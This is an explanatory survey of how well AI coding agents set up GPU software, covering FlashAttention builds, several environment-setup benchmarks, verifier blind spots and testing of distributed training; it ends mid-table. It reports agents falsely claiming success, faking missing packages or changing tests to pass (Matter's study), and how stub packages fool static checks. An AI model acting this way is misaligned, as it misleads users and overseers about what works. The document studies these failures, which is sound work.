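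Agents can often avoid compiling anything. PyPI has only FlashAttention's source code, but the project publishes compiled wheels on GitHub, and its build script tries to download a matching one before it compiles. The same command can therefore take seconds on one machine and hours on another, depending on whether a wheel exists for that combination of versions and whether the container can reach GitHub. Willison later learned about the automatic download, but it hadn't worked for him, and he didn't know why. The copies on Hugging Face exist because some build environments can't reach GitHub reliably. Each comes with a checksum, so a benchmark designer can ensure every image contains the same file.

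Building FlashAttention-3 from source takes more than an hour without parallel compilation. PyTorch began publishing official wheels for it that cover several CUDA versions, both types of CPU, and any PyTorch version from 2.9 on.

FlashAttention-4, which requires a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, has a package that contains only Python code. It compiles each kernel when a program first needs it, so users don't need `nvcc`. This makes installation easier, but compiler problems now appear while the program is running. Gao and colleagues describe a case in FlashAttention's newer code where the kernel compiler generated invalid code for the H100 after an upgrade from version 4.2.0 to 4.2.1. Going back to 4.2.0 solved the problem.

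### Why a finished build can still fail

A compiler can build CUDA code on a machine that has no GPU, or has a different GPU from the one the code is built for. A successful build is therefore little evidence that the code will run. Loading the extension shows that it is compatible with PyTorch, but doesn't launch a kernel.

If the extension has no code for the GPU, the first launch fails with the same "no kernel image" error as an unsuitable PyTorch build. *CUDA error*, a thread on vLLM's forum, shows the full message for an RTX 5090, including a warning that the line Python reports may be wrong. The CPU launches a kernel and continues without waiting for it, so the error can appear several operations later. Setting `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` makes the CPU wait, and Python then usually reports the right line. Without this setting, an agent may spend its time editing a function that works.

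Rebuilding doesn't always help. *Troubleshoot*, Hugging Face's help page for the bitsandbytes library, traces the same message to machines with several copies of CUDA, where the program loads one that is incompatible with its GPU or PyTorch build. Compiling the library from source can fail for the same reason if the search paths still include the other copies.

A kernel can also run and give wrong results, or fail only for certain inputs. In one of the 300 sampled reports that Gao and colleagues studied, a FlashAttention kernel failed when attention heads had size 8 or 16 but worked at 32. In another, xFormers returned invalid numbers for sequences longer than about 32,000 positions. In a third, FlashAttention's forward pass matched the reference, but its backward pass returned badly wrong gradients. Training with that kernel would run and save a model file, which is all the verifier in the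 invented task checks.

Over half of the 300 reports (155) described a failure in building, installing or loading the library, before any kernel ran. Another 122 described crashes, hangs or wrong results, and 23 described slow performance. Fixing the build would remove a large share of these problems, but a benchmark also has to run the kernels and compare their output with a reliable reference.

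### How SWE-GPU-Bench tests agents on compiled GPU code

*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 417 tasks from 30 GPU repositories, including Triton, TensorFlow and FlashInfer. Each task comes from a merged pull request, a change that the project's maintainers reviewed and accepted. The agent receives the repository as it was before the change and a description of what to achieve, and has to write the change. More than half of the original changes involve two or more programming languages, typically CUDA or C++ together with Python and build files.

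The researchers first filtered pull requests with fixed rules, then had GPT-5.2 judge whether each was clear, testable and suitable for an A100 or H100. For each remaining pull request, an agent in a GPU container worked out how to set up and test the repository. One of these pull requests changed CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library for building matrix-multiplication kernels, but gave no build instructions. The agent found `nvcc`, configured the build for `sm_90a`, compiled and linked the new test, and ran only that test. Code for `sm_90a` needs an H100, so the benchmark matches each task to one of the two GPU types.

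The researchers then repeated the commands in a clean container with no agent. They kept a task only if its tests failed on the old code and passed once they applied the original change, which they call the gold patch. This rules out tests that pass with or without the change and environments where even the correct change fails. Human reviewers also checked that the description didn't give away the solution and that the tests covered the intended change.

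During grading, the agent's change has to apply cleanly, compile and pass the hidden tests. The results for ten of the thirteen agents were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Agent | Compiles (%) | Passes the tests (%) | Share of compiled changes that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 58.3 | 58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100.0 | 58.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 56.7 | 58 |
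| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100.0 | 55.3 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.2 | 48.9 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.0 | 43.3 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.2 | 26.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.5 | 29.0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 57.8 | 33.0 | 57 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 47.0 | 33.0 | 70 |

The compilation rate is a poor guide to the final score. GPT-6 Astra's changes compiled every time, but over 40 percent of them failed the tests. Among the older agents, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest compilation rate, at 58.5 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's changes compiled far more often than DeepSeek-V3.1's, but it solved slightly fewer tasks.

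The last column shows no clear improvement between the oldest and newest agents, but newer models may still be better at writing GPU code. The older agents probably failed to compile the harder tasks, so they were tested on an easier set. The task sets also differ because Chen and colleagues revised the benchmark after some older models had become unavailable, so they scored those models only on the earlier tasks that were still valid.

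The newest models can also write code that compiles even when they can't run a compiler. In a separate experiment, each model received the files that needed changing and had one attempt, with no tools. GPT-6 Astra's changes still compiled every time, but only 49.2 percent passed the tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most from working as an agent, with its pass rate rising from 24.3 to 55.3 percent. Its changes compiled every time in both settings, so the improvement must have come from finding and fixing mistakes other than compile errors.

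Each agent attempted each task once. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by about one task, and with a few hundred tasks, chance alone could easily reorder the top four. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI and the others in OpenCode, so the scores partly reflect the software around the model.

### The performance tasks

For 39 of the 417 tasks, the benchmark also measures whether the change makes the code faster. A change must pass the correctness tests before its speed counts. Chen and colleagues report results for only four agents, all of them older:

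| Agent | Compiled | Passed the tests | Average gain of those that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 15 of 39 | 3 of 39 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 10 of 39 | 2 of 39 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 of 39 | 1 of 39 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest average because of a single task. The agents also passed different tasks, and Chen and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank them. The original changes improved performance by an average of 6.4 percent across all 39 tasks.

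In one FlashInfer task, GPT-5.1-Codex wrote correct code that missed most of the available speedup. Its version made an operation 2.1 percent faster, while the original change made it 11.4 percent faster. Both used the same basic approach and passed every test, but the agent's version recalculated some information on every call and made the CPU wait for a value from the GPU. The original prepared that information in advance.

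### What the prepared environment leaves out

SWE-GPU-Bench runs the setup commands before the agent starts and instructs it to reuse that environment, so the agent doesn't have to find a toolkit, match it to PyTorch or choose which GPU generation to compile for. A compilation rate of 100 percent therefore shows that the agent's changes compile in a working environment, but not that GPT-6 Astra could install FlashAttention on a machine without one.

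The researchers validated the tasks only on the A100 and H100, not on Blackwell GPUs or other manufacturers' hardware. They say that tasks tied to one compute capability, and all the speed measurements, would need rechecking on a different GPU. A laboratory with only RTX 5090s couldn't run the CUTLASS task as written.

The selection also favors software that can be built. GPT-5.1-Codex worked out the setup commands, and a pull request became a task only if those commands succeeded in a clean container. The benchmark therefore omits repositories whose environments the agent could not set up, which may be the ones where setup is hardest.

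## Can agents set up a working GPU environment on their own?

In the two benchmarks that test this most directly, the best agents got research code running on a GPU in about half of the tasks. ResearchEnvBench (March 2026) gives the agent a container with a working driver, while DeployBench (June 2026) gives it a cloud machine without one. In both benchmarks, agents also reported success for many environments that didn't work.

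### How ResearchEnvBench checks an environment

ResearchEnvBench has 44 repositories of recent AI research code. The agent starts in a container with two RTX 4090s but no machine-learning framework or CUDA toolkit, and has to use the repository and its documentation to work out what to install. It also writes a report on the finished environment, for example on whether PyTorch can use the GPU.

Hidden checks then test the result. One uses pyright, a tool that reads Python code without running it and lists the imports it can't find. The others run the entry point on the CPU, test whether the framework detects the GPU, and run the entry point on one GPU and then on several with DDP. These are smoke tests, so passing them doesn't mean a full training run would finish or reach the published accuracy.

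Four agents took the benchmark, two of them using the same software (Claude Code) with different models:

| Agent | Imports missing | Runs on CPU | GPU visible | Runs on one GPU | Runs on several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 23.6% | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 35 of 44 (79.5%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 11 of 32 (34.4%) |
| Claude Code (GLM-4.7) | 26.6% | 16 of 29 (55.2%) | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 21 of 43 (48.8%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) |
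| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 25.5% | 15 of 29 (51.7%) | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 18 of 43 (41.9%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) |
| NexAU (DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1) | 25.3% | 16 of 29 (55.2%) | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 21 of 43 (48.8%) | 11 of 32 (34.4%) |

The denominators differ because some checks don't apply to every repository, but the checks for GPU visibility and for running on a single GPU cover nearly the same repositories, so their results can be compared almost directly. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 made the GPU visible in 41 repositories and got 18 running. The single-GPU check leaves out one repository, so at least 22 had a visible GPU but an entry point that failed.

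Claude Code with GLM-4.7 succeeded on 21 of 43 repositories with one GPU and 12 of 32 with several, but this may not be a further drop. If the 32 repositories are all among the 43, the agent could have succeeded on between 10 and 21 of them with one GPU. A successful launch on several GPUs also leaves much of distributed training untested.

The totals contain one result per agent and repository, so they don't show how much the scores would change on a second attempt. With 43 repositories, a rate near 45 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 15 points. The single-GPU scores differ by at most three repositories, which is too few to rank the agents.

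The number of unresolved imports was a poor predictor of whether the GPU worked. Codex left the fewest imports unresolved, 675 of 2,858, but also made the GPU visible least often. All four agents left about a quarter of the imports unresolved but still got over 40 percent of the repositories running on one GPU. Many of those imports probably belong to parts of the code that the entry point never uses.

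Using more tokens didn't clearly help. NexAU used about 957,000 tokens per repository, roughly 20 times as many as Codex, but both got the same number of repositories running on several GPUs. The two agents also use different models and software, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more tokens.

### The missing operators in Sapiens

The failed runs usually lacked a dependency specific to the repository, often a native extension such as FlashAttention. Some lacked small utilities for logging training, such as wandb and tensorboard, which some scripts need in order to start. The main framework, such as PyTorch, was rarely missing, but some repositories needed a second one, such as JAX or TensorFlow, that the agent had overlooked.

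Codex and NexAU each built an environment for Sapiens, a repository of vision models from Meta, that passed the GPU check but couldn't run the training code. Sapiens depends on mmcv, a computer-vision library that has both ordinary Python code and compiled operators. The training code imports `mmcv.ops`, which needs a native extension called `mmcv._ext`. Neither environment had that extension, though `import mmcv` can succeed without it. Training stopped with a `ModuleNotFoundError` before any useful work began, so the agents failed the CPU check as well as the GPU ones.

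The agents had to find or compile a copy of mmcv that matched their combination of PyTorch and CUDA, a step that requirement files rarely mention. Codex spent 12.4 minutes on Sapiens and built an 11.67 GB environment, both nearly double its average. NexAU's environment was almost as large, and both environments failed because the compiled mmcv extension was missing. Importing `mmcv.ops` instead of `mmcv` would have revealed the problem in seconds.

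### Counting false claims of success

ResearchEnvBench compared each agent's report with the hidden checks and counted the false claims. Codex made 4, NexAU made 16, and Claude Code made 18 with GLM-4.7 and 20 with Sonnet 4.5.

In 55 of these 58 claims, an agent said that something worked when it didn't. The other three got a fact wrong, such as the location of Python or the version of an installed package. In one case, an agent reported that nano-vllm, a small program for running language models, was ready, but the first check failed because FlashAttention was missing. According to the researchers, the agents often inferred from a clean installation log that an environment worked, without running the relevant test.

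Codex's low count doesn't mean it built better environments. Across the four checks that run something, Codex failed a total of 66 times and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 failed 62 times. But Codex often wrote `null`, meaning unknown, where the other agents wrote that a feature worked. The benchmark counts only false claims of success, so an agent that wrote `null` in every field would get a perfect score.

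A fairer comparison would also account for how many claims each agent made, since four false claims out of ten would be a worse record than 20 out of 150. Still, an honest "unknown" has some value to users, who then know what to check before starting an expensive training run.

### DeployBench starts without a driver

DeployBench covers a wider range of software, with 51 tasks from papers and projects published between 2008 and 2025. Of these, 25 are in AI and machine learning, 19 in computer systems and 7 in scientific computing. Each task gives the agent a paper, its code and a fresh machine running Ubuntu 22.04. For the 22 tasks that need a GPU, the machine has one NVIDIA L4 with 24 gigabytes of memory, and falling back to the CPU doesn't count as success. The instructions rule out Docker and also conda, which people often use to get an older version of Python or the CUDA toolkit.

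Wang and colleagues first set up each project themselves, then chose an experiment from its paper that was short enough to be practical but still used the main parts of the code. For each project, they also wrote a reference script that repeats the setup on a fresh machine. All 51 scripts led to a passing result, so an agent's failure can't be due to an impossible task.

After the agent stops, the verifier runs the chosen experiment and checks it in two stages. A general check searches the logs for common problems such as missing packages, failed compilation, crashes and out-of-memory errors. If it finds none, a check written for that task looks for the expected files, output or other evidence that the experiment worked. These checks accept output in alternative locations to avoid failing good work.

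The five models all ran in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. Wang and colleagues give separate results for AI tasks but not for GPU tasks. All 22 GPU tasks are among the 25 AI ones, however, which narrows down how many each model could have solved:

| Model | All tasks (%) | AI tasks solved, of 25 | GPU tasks solved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0 | 13 | 10 to 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1 | 8 | 5 to 8 |
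| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro differed by only two solved tasks overall, and each model attempted each task once. GPT-5.3-Codex solved just over half of both the AI and the systems tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 32 percent of the AI tasks and 63 percent of the systems tasks. The driver and CUDA work may explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lower score on AI tasks, but those tasks also differ from the systems tasks in other ways.

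One of the GPU tasks uses the code for the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an early method for generating images. The failed setup had the wrong version of Theano (a framework older than PyTorch) and an outdated copy of another library. It also lacked `nvcc` and cuDNN. Fixing only one of these problems would not have made the code work.

Such combinations were common in the 19 tasks that no model solved. Wang and colleagues had another agent diagnose each failed run and sorted its reports by keyword. All 19 tasks had at least two kinds of problem, and 16 had three or more. The sorting is rough. It attributes GPU problems to 23 tasks, but only 22 need a GPU.

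### When agents stop too early

The five models failed 181 times in total. In 102 of those failures the agent chose to stop, and in the rest it ran out of time or steps. The instructions asked each agent to leave a file stating whether the setup was a success, partial or failed:

| Model | Failures | Agent chose to stop | Of those, reported success | Of those, reported partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
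| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 37 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Grok-4.20 | 45 | 28 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47 | 42 | 17 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues say the agents' main problem is judging when they are finished, but this finding depends heavily on the two weakest models, which account for 70 of the 102 early stops. The three strongest models more often ran out of time or steps. Some of those runs might have succeeded on a machine that compiled or downloaded faster.

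Agents that stop early do not always report that the work is done. Wang and colleagues count the 32 "partial" reports as mismatches with the verifier, but an agent that reports a partial setup has warned its user that something is missing. That warning was reliable, since only one of the 33 runs that stopped with a "partial" report passed. The 60 false reports of success are more serious. They make up a third of all failures, including every failure in which one of the three strongest models stopped early.

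In 86 of these 102 cases, the agent had run a real script or program from the project, or a training or inference command, before stopping. In the other 16, it had only imported a package, printed a help message, tried a toy example or written the report.

GPT-5.3-Codex's attempt at AdaLoRA shows how a reasonable-looking test can fail to check what matters. AdaLoRA adapts a language model to a new task by training a small number of added parameters. The agent installed a CUDA build of PyTorch and the project's own package, `loralib`, then wrote a smoke test that built a tiny model from one of the package's layers. The test passed, so the agent reported success and stopped.

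The verifier instead ran the paper's training script, which adapts a language model called DeBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The script stopped because `huggingface_hub` was missing. The agent's toy model had shown that `loralib` worked, but it didn't use several Hugging Face packages that the script needs.

The instructions may have contributed to this failure. The agent was told to run a simple smoke test, such as a small demo, and not the paper's full experiments, and a tiny model fits that description. But the agent was also told to install the project's dependencies and that the user would later run experiments in that environment. A short run of the paper's own script would have met all of these requirements.

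In 99 of the 181 failed runs, only the task-specific check detected the failure. With the general log check alone, the pass rate across all five models would have been 68 percent instead of 29.

After a failed command, successful agents were also more likely to read the logs or change the command. They did so 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.3 percent in failed runs, where agents more often waited or repeated the same step. Part of this difference comes from how the models used OpenHands, which stops waiting for a long command unless the agent sets a time limit. GPT-5.3-Codex set one for every command, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did so for only 2 percent. GPU setups involve many slow downloads and builds, so an agent can lose time by not setting this limit.

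### What imports and builds can miss

Checks like DeployBench's take a lot of work to write, and larger benchmarks usually rely on simpler ones. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) used pyright to test setups for 329 Python repositories. For another 665 repositories in Java or Kotlin, it checked whether the code compiled. *EnvBench* acknowledges that these checks miss problems that appear only when the program runs, but the checks were light enough to use on nearly a thousand repositories.

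The best agent, which used GPT-4o, passed the check for 6.69 percent of the Python repositories. The score is low partly because Eliseeva and colleagues had removed every repository that a simple script could set up, and partly because a single unresolved import was enough to fail. The ResearchEnvBench results suggest that many such imports don't matter to the main program, so this check can fail an environment that works.

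A static check such as pyright can also pass an environment that doesn't work. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared pyright's results with the results of importing the dependencies. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports that 90 percent of repositories passed the pyright check but only 38 percent passed the real imports.

Building a container image successfully says even less about whether the code runs. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Repo2Run*, had several tools write build instructions for 420 Python repositories, and then checked whether the tests could run in the finished image:

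| Tool | Images that built | Images where tests could run |
|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | 420 | 361 |
| Language model given the README | 200 | 93 |
| SWE-agent | 113 | 38 |
| pipreqs (no language model) | 125 | 25 |

Repo2Run undid each command that failed, so it never produced a broken build, but 59 of its images still couldn't run the tests. For the other tools, fewer than half of the images that built successfully could run the tests.

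Hu and colleagues counted an environment as working if the tests could run, whether or not they passed, because a repository's tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the setup. But in GPU code, a test might fail with the "no kernel image" error, which means that the environment is unusable. Matter found that the released version of Repo2Run checks even less. It has the test program import the test files and list their tests, but doesn't run them.

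Even a full test run can be misleading. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnvAgent* that a project may silently skip tests when an optional dependency is missing. Many GPU projects also skip their GPU tests when they can't find a GPU. With a CPU-only copy of PyTorch, the test report can therefore be clean even though none of the GPU code has run.

Each of these checks would respond differently to the faults that agents leave behind:

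| Fault | pyright | Building the image | Listing the tests | Running the entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary package is missing | Usually detects it | Usually misses it | Detects it if a test file imports the package | Detects it if the run uses the package |
| Compiled operators are missing, as in Sapiens | Probably misses it | Misses it | Detects it if a test file imports them | Detects it |
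| PyTorch has no code for this GPU | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Detects it |
| PyTorch has no GPU support at all | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | May miss it if the code falls back to the CPU |

The last row is why a verifier also has to confirm that the GPU did the work, as DeployBench's does for its GPU tasks.

Zhou and colleagues replaced fixed checks with two language-model agents. One looks for faults in the environment by importing packages, trying commands from the README and running the tests. The other checks whether each reported fault is real. By this measure, SetupX, the team's own setup agent, succeeded on 92 of 100 repositories drawn from EnvBench, and Claude Code succeeded on 73. Both setup agents used Qwen3.5-Plus, as did the judging agents. The method can cover hundreds of repositories without a handwritten verifier for each, but it relies on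 a language model to detect shortcuts taken by the setup agent.

### When agents invent a missing package

Matter tested what agents do when a correct setup is impossible. Each of four small repositories needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a private company server. The agent could make the tests pass only by changing them or writing a fake version of the package.

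SetupX, running Qwen3.5-Plus, faked the setup in all 16 runs where its prompt contained no rule against it. Adding an explicit rule to the prompt reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. Putting the same rule in the repository's documentation made little difference, and 21 of 24 runs still ended in a fake setup, partly because many agents never opened the file. Both SetupX and Repo2Run marked most of the fake setups as successful, even though SetupX has separate agents to verify the results.

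None of these repositories involved a GPU, but an agent could take the same shortcut with compiled GPU packages. An agent that can't build FlashAttention could create an empty Python package called `flash_attn`, which would satisfy pyright and a plain import. Running the entry point would probably expose an empty package, but not one that replaced the fast kernels with slow, correct PyTorch code. Whether such a replacement should count as a success depends on whether the benchmark tests installation or only requires the experiment to run.

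Writing replacement code can also be a legitimate repair. One DeployBench task used a 2011 storage system whose code relied on features that a library had since removed. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that supplied those features using standard C++, changed eight other files and passed the verifier. GPT-5.4-Mini tried simpler text substitutions on the same task, failed and correctly reported that the setup was only partial.

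In Matter's tests, agents did best when they had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Matter built a simple agent to try this combination and saw no cheating in 16 runs, whether the model was Qwen3.5-Plus or GPT-5.6 Luna. For Repo2Run, Matter also had to replace the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. These results are a reason for benchmarks to keep an "unknown" or "impossible" option in the agent's report, even if some agents use it to avoid making claims.

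### Results for newer models

No results on ResearchEnvBench or DeployBench have been published for the leading models of late 2026, so the existing scores probably understate what current agents can do. In SWE-GPU-Bench, newer models' changes compile far more often than older models' do, but that benchmark supplies a working environment, so it doesn't test whether agents could build one.

The closest test of newer models uses web services rather than GPU research code. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 tasks that required configuring an application so that its parts would start, connect and keep working. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 75.0 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 72.8 percent, and the weakest model 52.9 percent. The grader discards the agent's running system and rebuilds it from the submitted files, so a fix that exists only on the agent's machine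 doesn't count.

Ding and colleagues also had an engineer direct Claude Sonnet 5 on 25 of the tasks. Together they solved 92 percent, compared with 72 percent for the model alone. The difference is only five tasks, and only one engineer took part, but the result suggests that fixing some of the remaining failures depends more on better direction than on a stronger model.

A low setup score can come from the software around the model as much as from the model itself. Cheng and colleagues tested EnvAgent, which divides a setup among specialized agents that inspect the repository and hardware, write the build instructions and diagnose failures. With the same models, EnvAgent produced an average of 43.5 working environments out of 54, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code, but it used 2 to 10 times as many tokens. The study used inexpensive older models, so it doesn't show how the strongest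 ones would do.

Agents still make false claims of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026) found that agents often left work unfinished and gave misleading accounts of it. This may be because training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task without reliably checking whether they did.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026) examined false statements in coding agents' reports and found that 235 of them (69.3 percent) overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 of those, the agent had completed one step or passed a limited check and treated that as proof that the whole thing worked, much as GPT-5.3-Codex did with its tiny AdaLoRA model.

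## Why is distributed training hard to test?

A training script can start on eight GPUs, report a falling loss and save a model even though some gradients never left the GPU that computed them. A distributed program has to start its processes, train the way one very large GPU would, and run faster with more GPUs. A smoke test checks only that the processes start. Checking the training and the speedup requires something to compare the run with, and often more GPUs than a benchmark has.

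### One training step in DDP

The command `torchrun --nproc_per_node=8 train.py` runs a script on eight GPUs. The first two steps below happen once, and the others make up the training itself:

1. The launcher starts eight copies of the script, one per GPU.
2. The copies connect to an agreed network address and form a group. Each has a rank from 0 to 7, which determines its GPU and its share of the data.
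3. The data sampler shuffles the dataset identically in every process and deals it out like cards. Rank 0 takes the first, ninth and seventeenth examples, rank 1 takes the second, tenth and eighteenth, and so on.
4. Each process runs the model on its own 32 examples and computes the gradients.
5. NCCL adds up the gradients from all eight GPUs and gives every GPU the total, an operation known as an all-reduce. The total is then divided by eight.
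6. Each process updates its own copy of the model with the averaged gradients.

The copies start identical and always apply the same update, so they stay identical without exchanging weights again. To save time, PyTorch groups the gradients into buckets and starts exchanging the first bucket while the GPUs are still computing the remaining gradients.

If GPU number k computes the gradient g_k, the average over N GPUs is:

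`g = (g_1 + g_2 + ... + g_N) / N`

When each g_k is an average over 32 examples, g is the average over all 256, which is what a single GPU would compute for the whole batch. This works only if each GPU has the same number of examples. If one GPU has 32 examples and another has 8, each example in the smaller share counts four times as much. This problem is common when training language models, because texts differ in length and one GPU's batch can contain many more tokens than another's.

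### The same script on two GPUs

Suppose a paper's training script uses eight GPUs with 32 examples on each, but a benchmark has only two GPUs. The script still runs, but each update now uses 64 examples instead of 256, and there are about four times as many updates per epoch (one pass through the data).

Gradient accumulation can restore the original batch size. Each GPU processes four batches of 32 in a row and adds up the gradients, and the script updates the model only after the fourth:

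| Setup | Examples per update | Updates per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs × 32 examples | 256 | 196 |
| 2 GPUs × 32 examples | 64 | 782 |
| 2 GPUs × 32 examples × 4 batches | 256 | 196 |

The script also has to divide each loss by four, or the gradients will be four times too large. Even then, the two-GPU run can differ from the original in several ways.

Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. In ordinary DDP, each GPU computes these over its own 32 examples, so gradient accumulation doesn't change the number of examples used. But the running averages that the model uses at test time now get four updates per weight update instead of one. If the script synchronizes batch normalization across GPUs, each mean and variance covers 64 examples instead of 256, even with accumulation.

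With PyTorch's standard sampler and the same seed, each full update uses the same 256 examples in both setups, because both take the next 256 from the same shuffled list. Random changes to the images, such as crops, will still differ because each process draws its own random numbers. A repository that divides its data files among the GPUs in its own way may also process the examples in a different order. Rounding differs slightly because the GPUs add the gradients in a different order.

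The learning rate is easy to get wrong when a run moves from eight GPUs to two and accumulates gradients over four batches to keep the total batch size at 256. If the script advances its schedule after every batch rather than every update, the learning rate will fall four times too fast. Some scripts also multiply the learning rate by the number of GPUs, which makes it a quarter of the original even though the total batch size hasn't changed.

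The end of an epoch also needs care. After 195 full updates, 80 of the 50,000 images remain. Eight GPUs process them as a final batch of 10 per GPU. Two GPUs each have a batch of 32 and a batch of 8 left, so they don't reach the fourth batch, which should trigger the update. The script might drop these images, carry their gradients into the next epoch or update anyway. If it updates and still divides the summed gradients by four, the result will be about half the right size.

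### Three levels of test

None of these mistakes stops the script, so a benchmark has to decide how much its verifier should check.

The first level of testing checks that the processes start, find one another and communicate. In a simple test, each of eight GPUs contributes its rank, from 0 to 7, to an all-reduce that sums them, and the test checks that every GPU gets 28. Launching a repository's own script on several GPUs tests more of the code but is still a first-level test. ResearchEnvBench's agents managed such a launch for just over a third of the repositories.

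At the second level, the training is mathematically correct. One way to test this is to turn off random features such as dropout, give two processes 32 examples each, and compare their averaged gradients with those from a single process given all 64. The results should match apart from rounding, unless the model uses a layer such as ordinary batch normalization, whose output depends on how the examples are grouped.

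At the third level, the program runs efficiently on more GPUs. Testing this requires timing the program at several GPU counts and checking that its results are correct at each one. A program that never exchanges gradients would do very well on a test that measured only speed, because it spends no time on communication.

### When one process stops the others

An all-reduce can't finish until every process has joined it. Suppose one of eight processes, rank 3, gets an invalid loss and the script skips the rest of that step, while the other seven start the all-reduce and wait. If rank 3 goes on to the next batch, its next all-reduce may be matched with the one already waiting, and the GPUs will then average gradients from different steps. If rank 3 has run out of data, the others wait until a time limit ends the run. PyTorch's default limit for NCCL is ten minutes, a quarter of the agent's time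 in the invented 40-minute task. The error message may come from one of the waiting processes rather than from rank 3, so the agent may check the wrong log first.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) groups hangs with crashes as failures that software can detect automatically, because a timeout will catch them. Choosing the timeout is harder. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon uses to speed up the training of large language models. One setting it lists made a training job hang at the first step, and another made each step take about 1,800 seconds. A verifier with a ten-minute timeout would give both the same result, although the second job was still running.

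### Errors that the loss doesn't show

Fan and colleagues also measured how well a short run can detect incorrect training. Their agent may change almost any setting of the training software, so a separate program checks that each faster version still trains the same model. Before a run, this program compares the settings with a list of changes known to affect training. After the run, it compares the first-step loss with that of the original version and rejects the new version if the two differ by more than 5 percent.

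To test these checks, the researchers introduced faults on purpose and added some real defects they had found in the software:

| Fault | Change in first-step loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shifted by one token | +190% to +872% | Caught by the loss check |
| Different total batch size | +0.2% | Caught by the settings check |
| Learning rate ten times too high | −0.02% | Caught by the settings check |
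| One bucket of gradients never exchanged | 0.00% | Missed |
| Some gradients summed instead of averaged | 0.00% | Missed |

Across all the tests, the checks accepted all 460 legitimate runs. They caught all 29 faults in the settings and all 5 coding faults that affected the model's predictions. They missed the other 9 coding faults, most of which affected only the updates.

The missing gradient exchange does not affect the first loss because the model computes that loss before its first update. The batch-size result also applies to the two-GPU example. Training on 64 examples instead of 256 would probably pass a test that checked only the first loss. A verifier should therefore read the batch size and GPU count directly.

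Checking a few more training steps doesn't help much. The second loss revealed none of the nine missed faults, partly because training began with a very low learning rate. From the third step on, the losses of correct runs of the same recipe diverged, by as much as 16.5 percent on one model. The size of the first gradient was no more useful, since legitimate changes altered it by −68 to +907 percent. A verifier that runs three training steps, like the one in the invented task, would therefore miss faults of this kind.

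A long run gives more convincing evidence that a faster training recipe matches the original. Fan and colleagues trained one of their faster recipes twice, for 1,000 steps each time. Over the last 100 steps, its loss differed from the original's by 0.89 percent on average, about as much as the two runs of the faster recipe differed from each other (0.93 percent). But this test used 64 GPUs, which would be too expensive for most benchmarks to use on every task.

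Comparing the values computed during a distributed run with those from a trusted reference version can find errors sooner. *TTrace* (2025) compares tensors this way and estimates how much difference rounding alone could cause. It found 11 known silent bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large language models. The method needs a working reference, which a research repository may not have.

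Checking the model alone would miss most of these problems. *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that tests a PyTorch model before training starts, was evaluated partly on a published set of 18 silent training errors. It could not detect 15 of them because they were outside the model, for instance in the training loop, in distributed training or in transfers that lost data between GPUs.

### What a CPU or a single GPU can test

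A benchmark can test part of distributed training on cheaper hardware. PyTorch can start several processes on one CPU and connect them through Gloo, a communication library that doesn't need GPUs. A single GPU can run the real GPU kernels, but NCCL normally doesn't allow two processes to share a GPU, so the usual single-GPU test has only one process.

A test that runs only one process can't detect either of the two gradient faults that Fan and colleagues' checks missed. With N = 1 in the gradient-averaging formula, the sum equals the average, and skipping the exchange changes nothing. A test with two CPU processes could detect both faults, provided it compares the gradients with those of a single process.

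| Problem | Several CPU processes | One GPU | Two GPUs in one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
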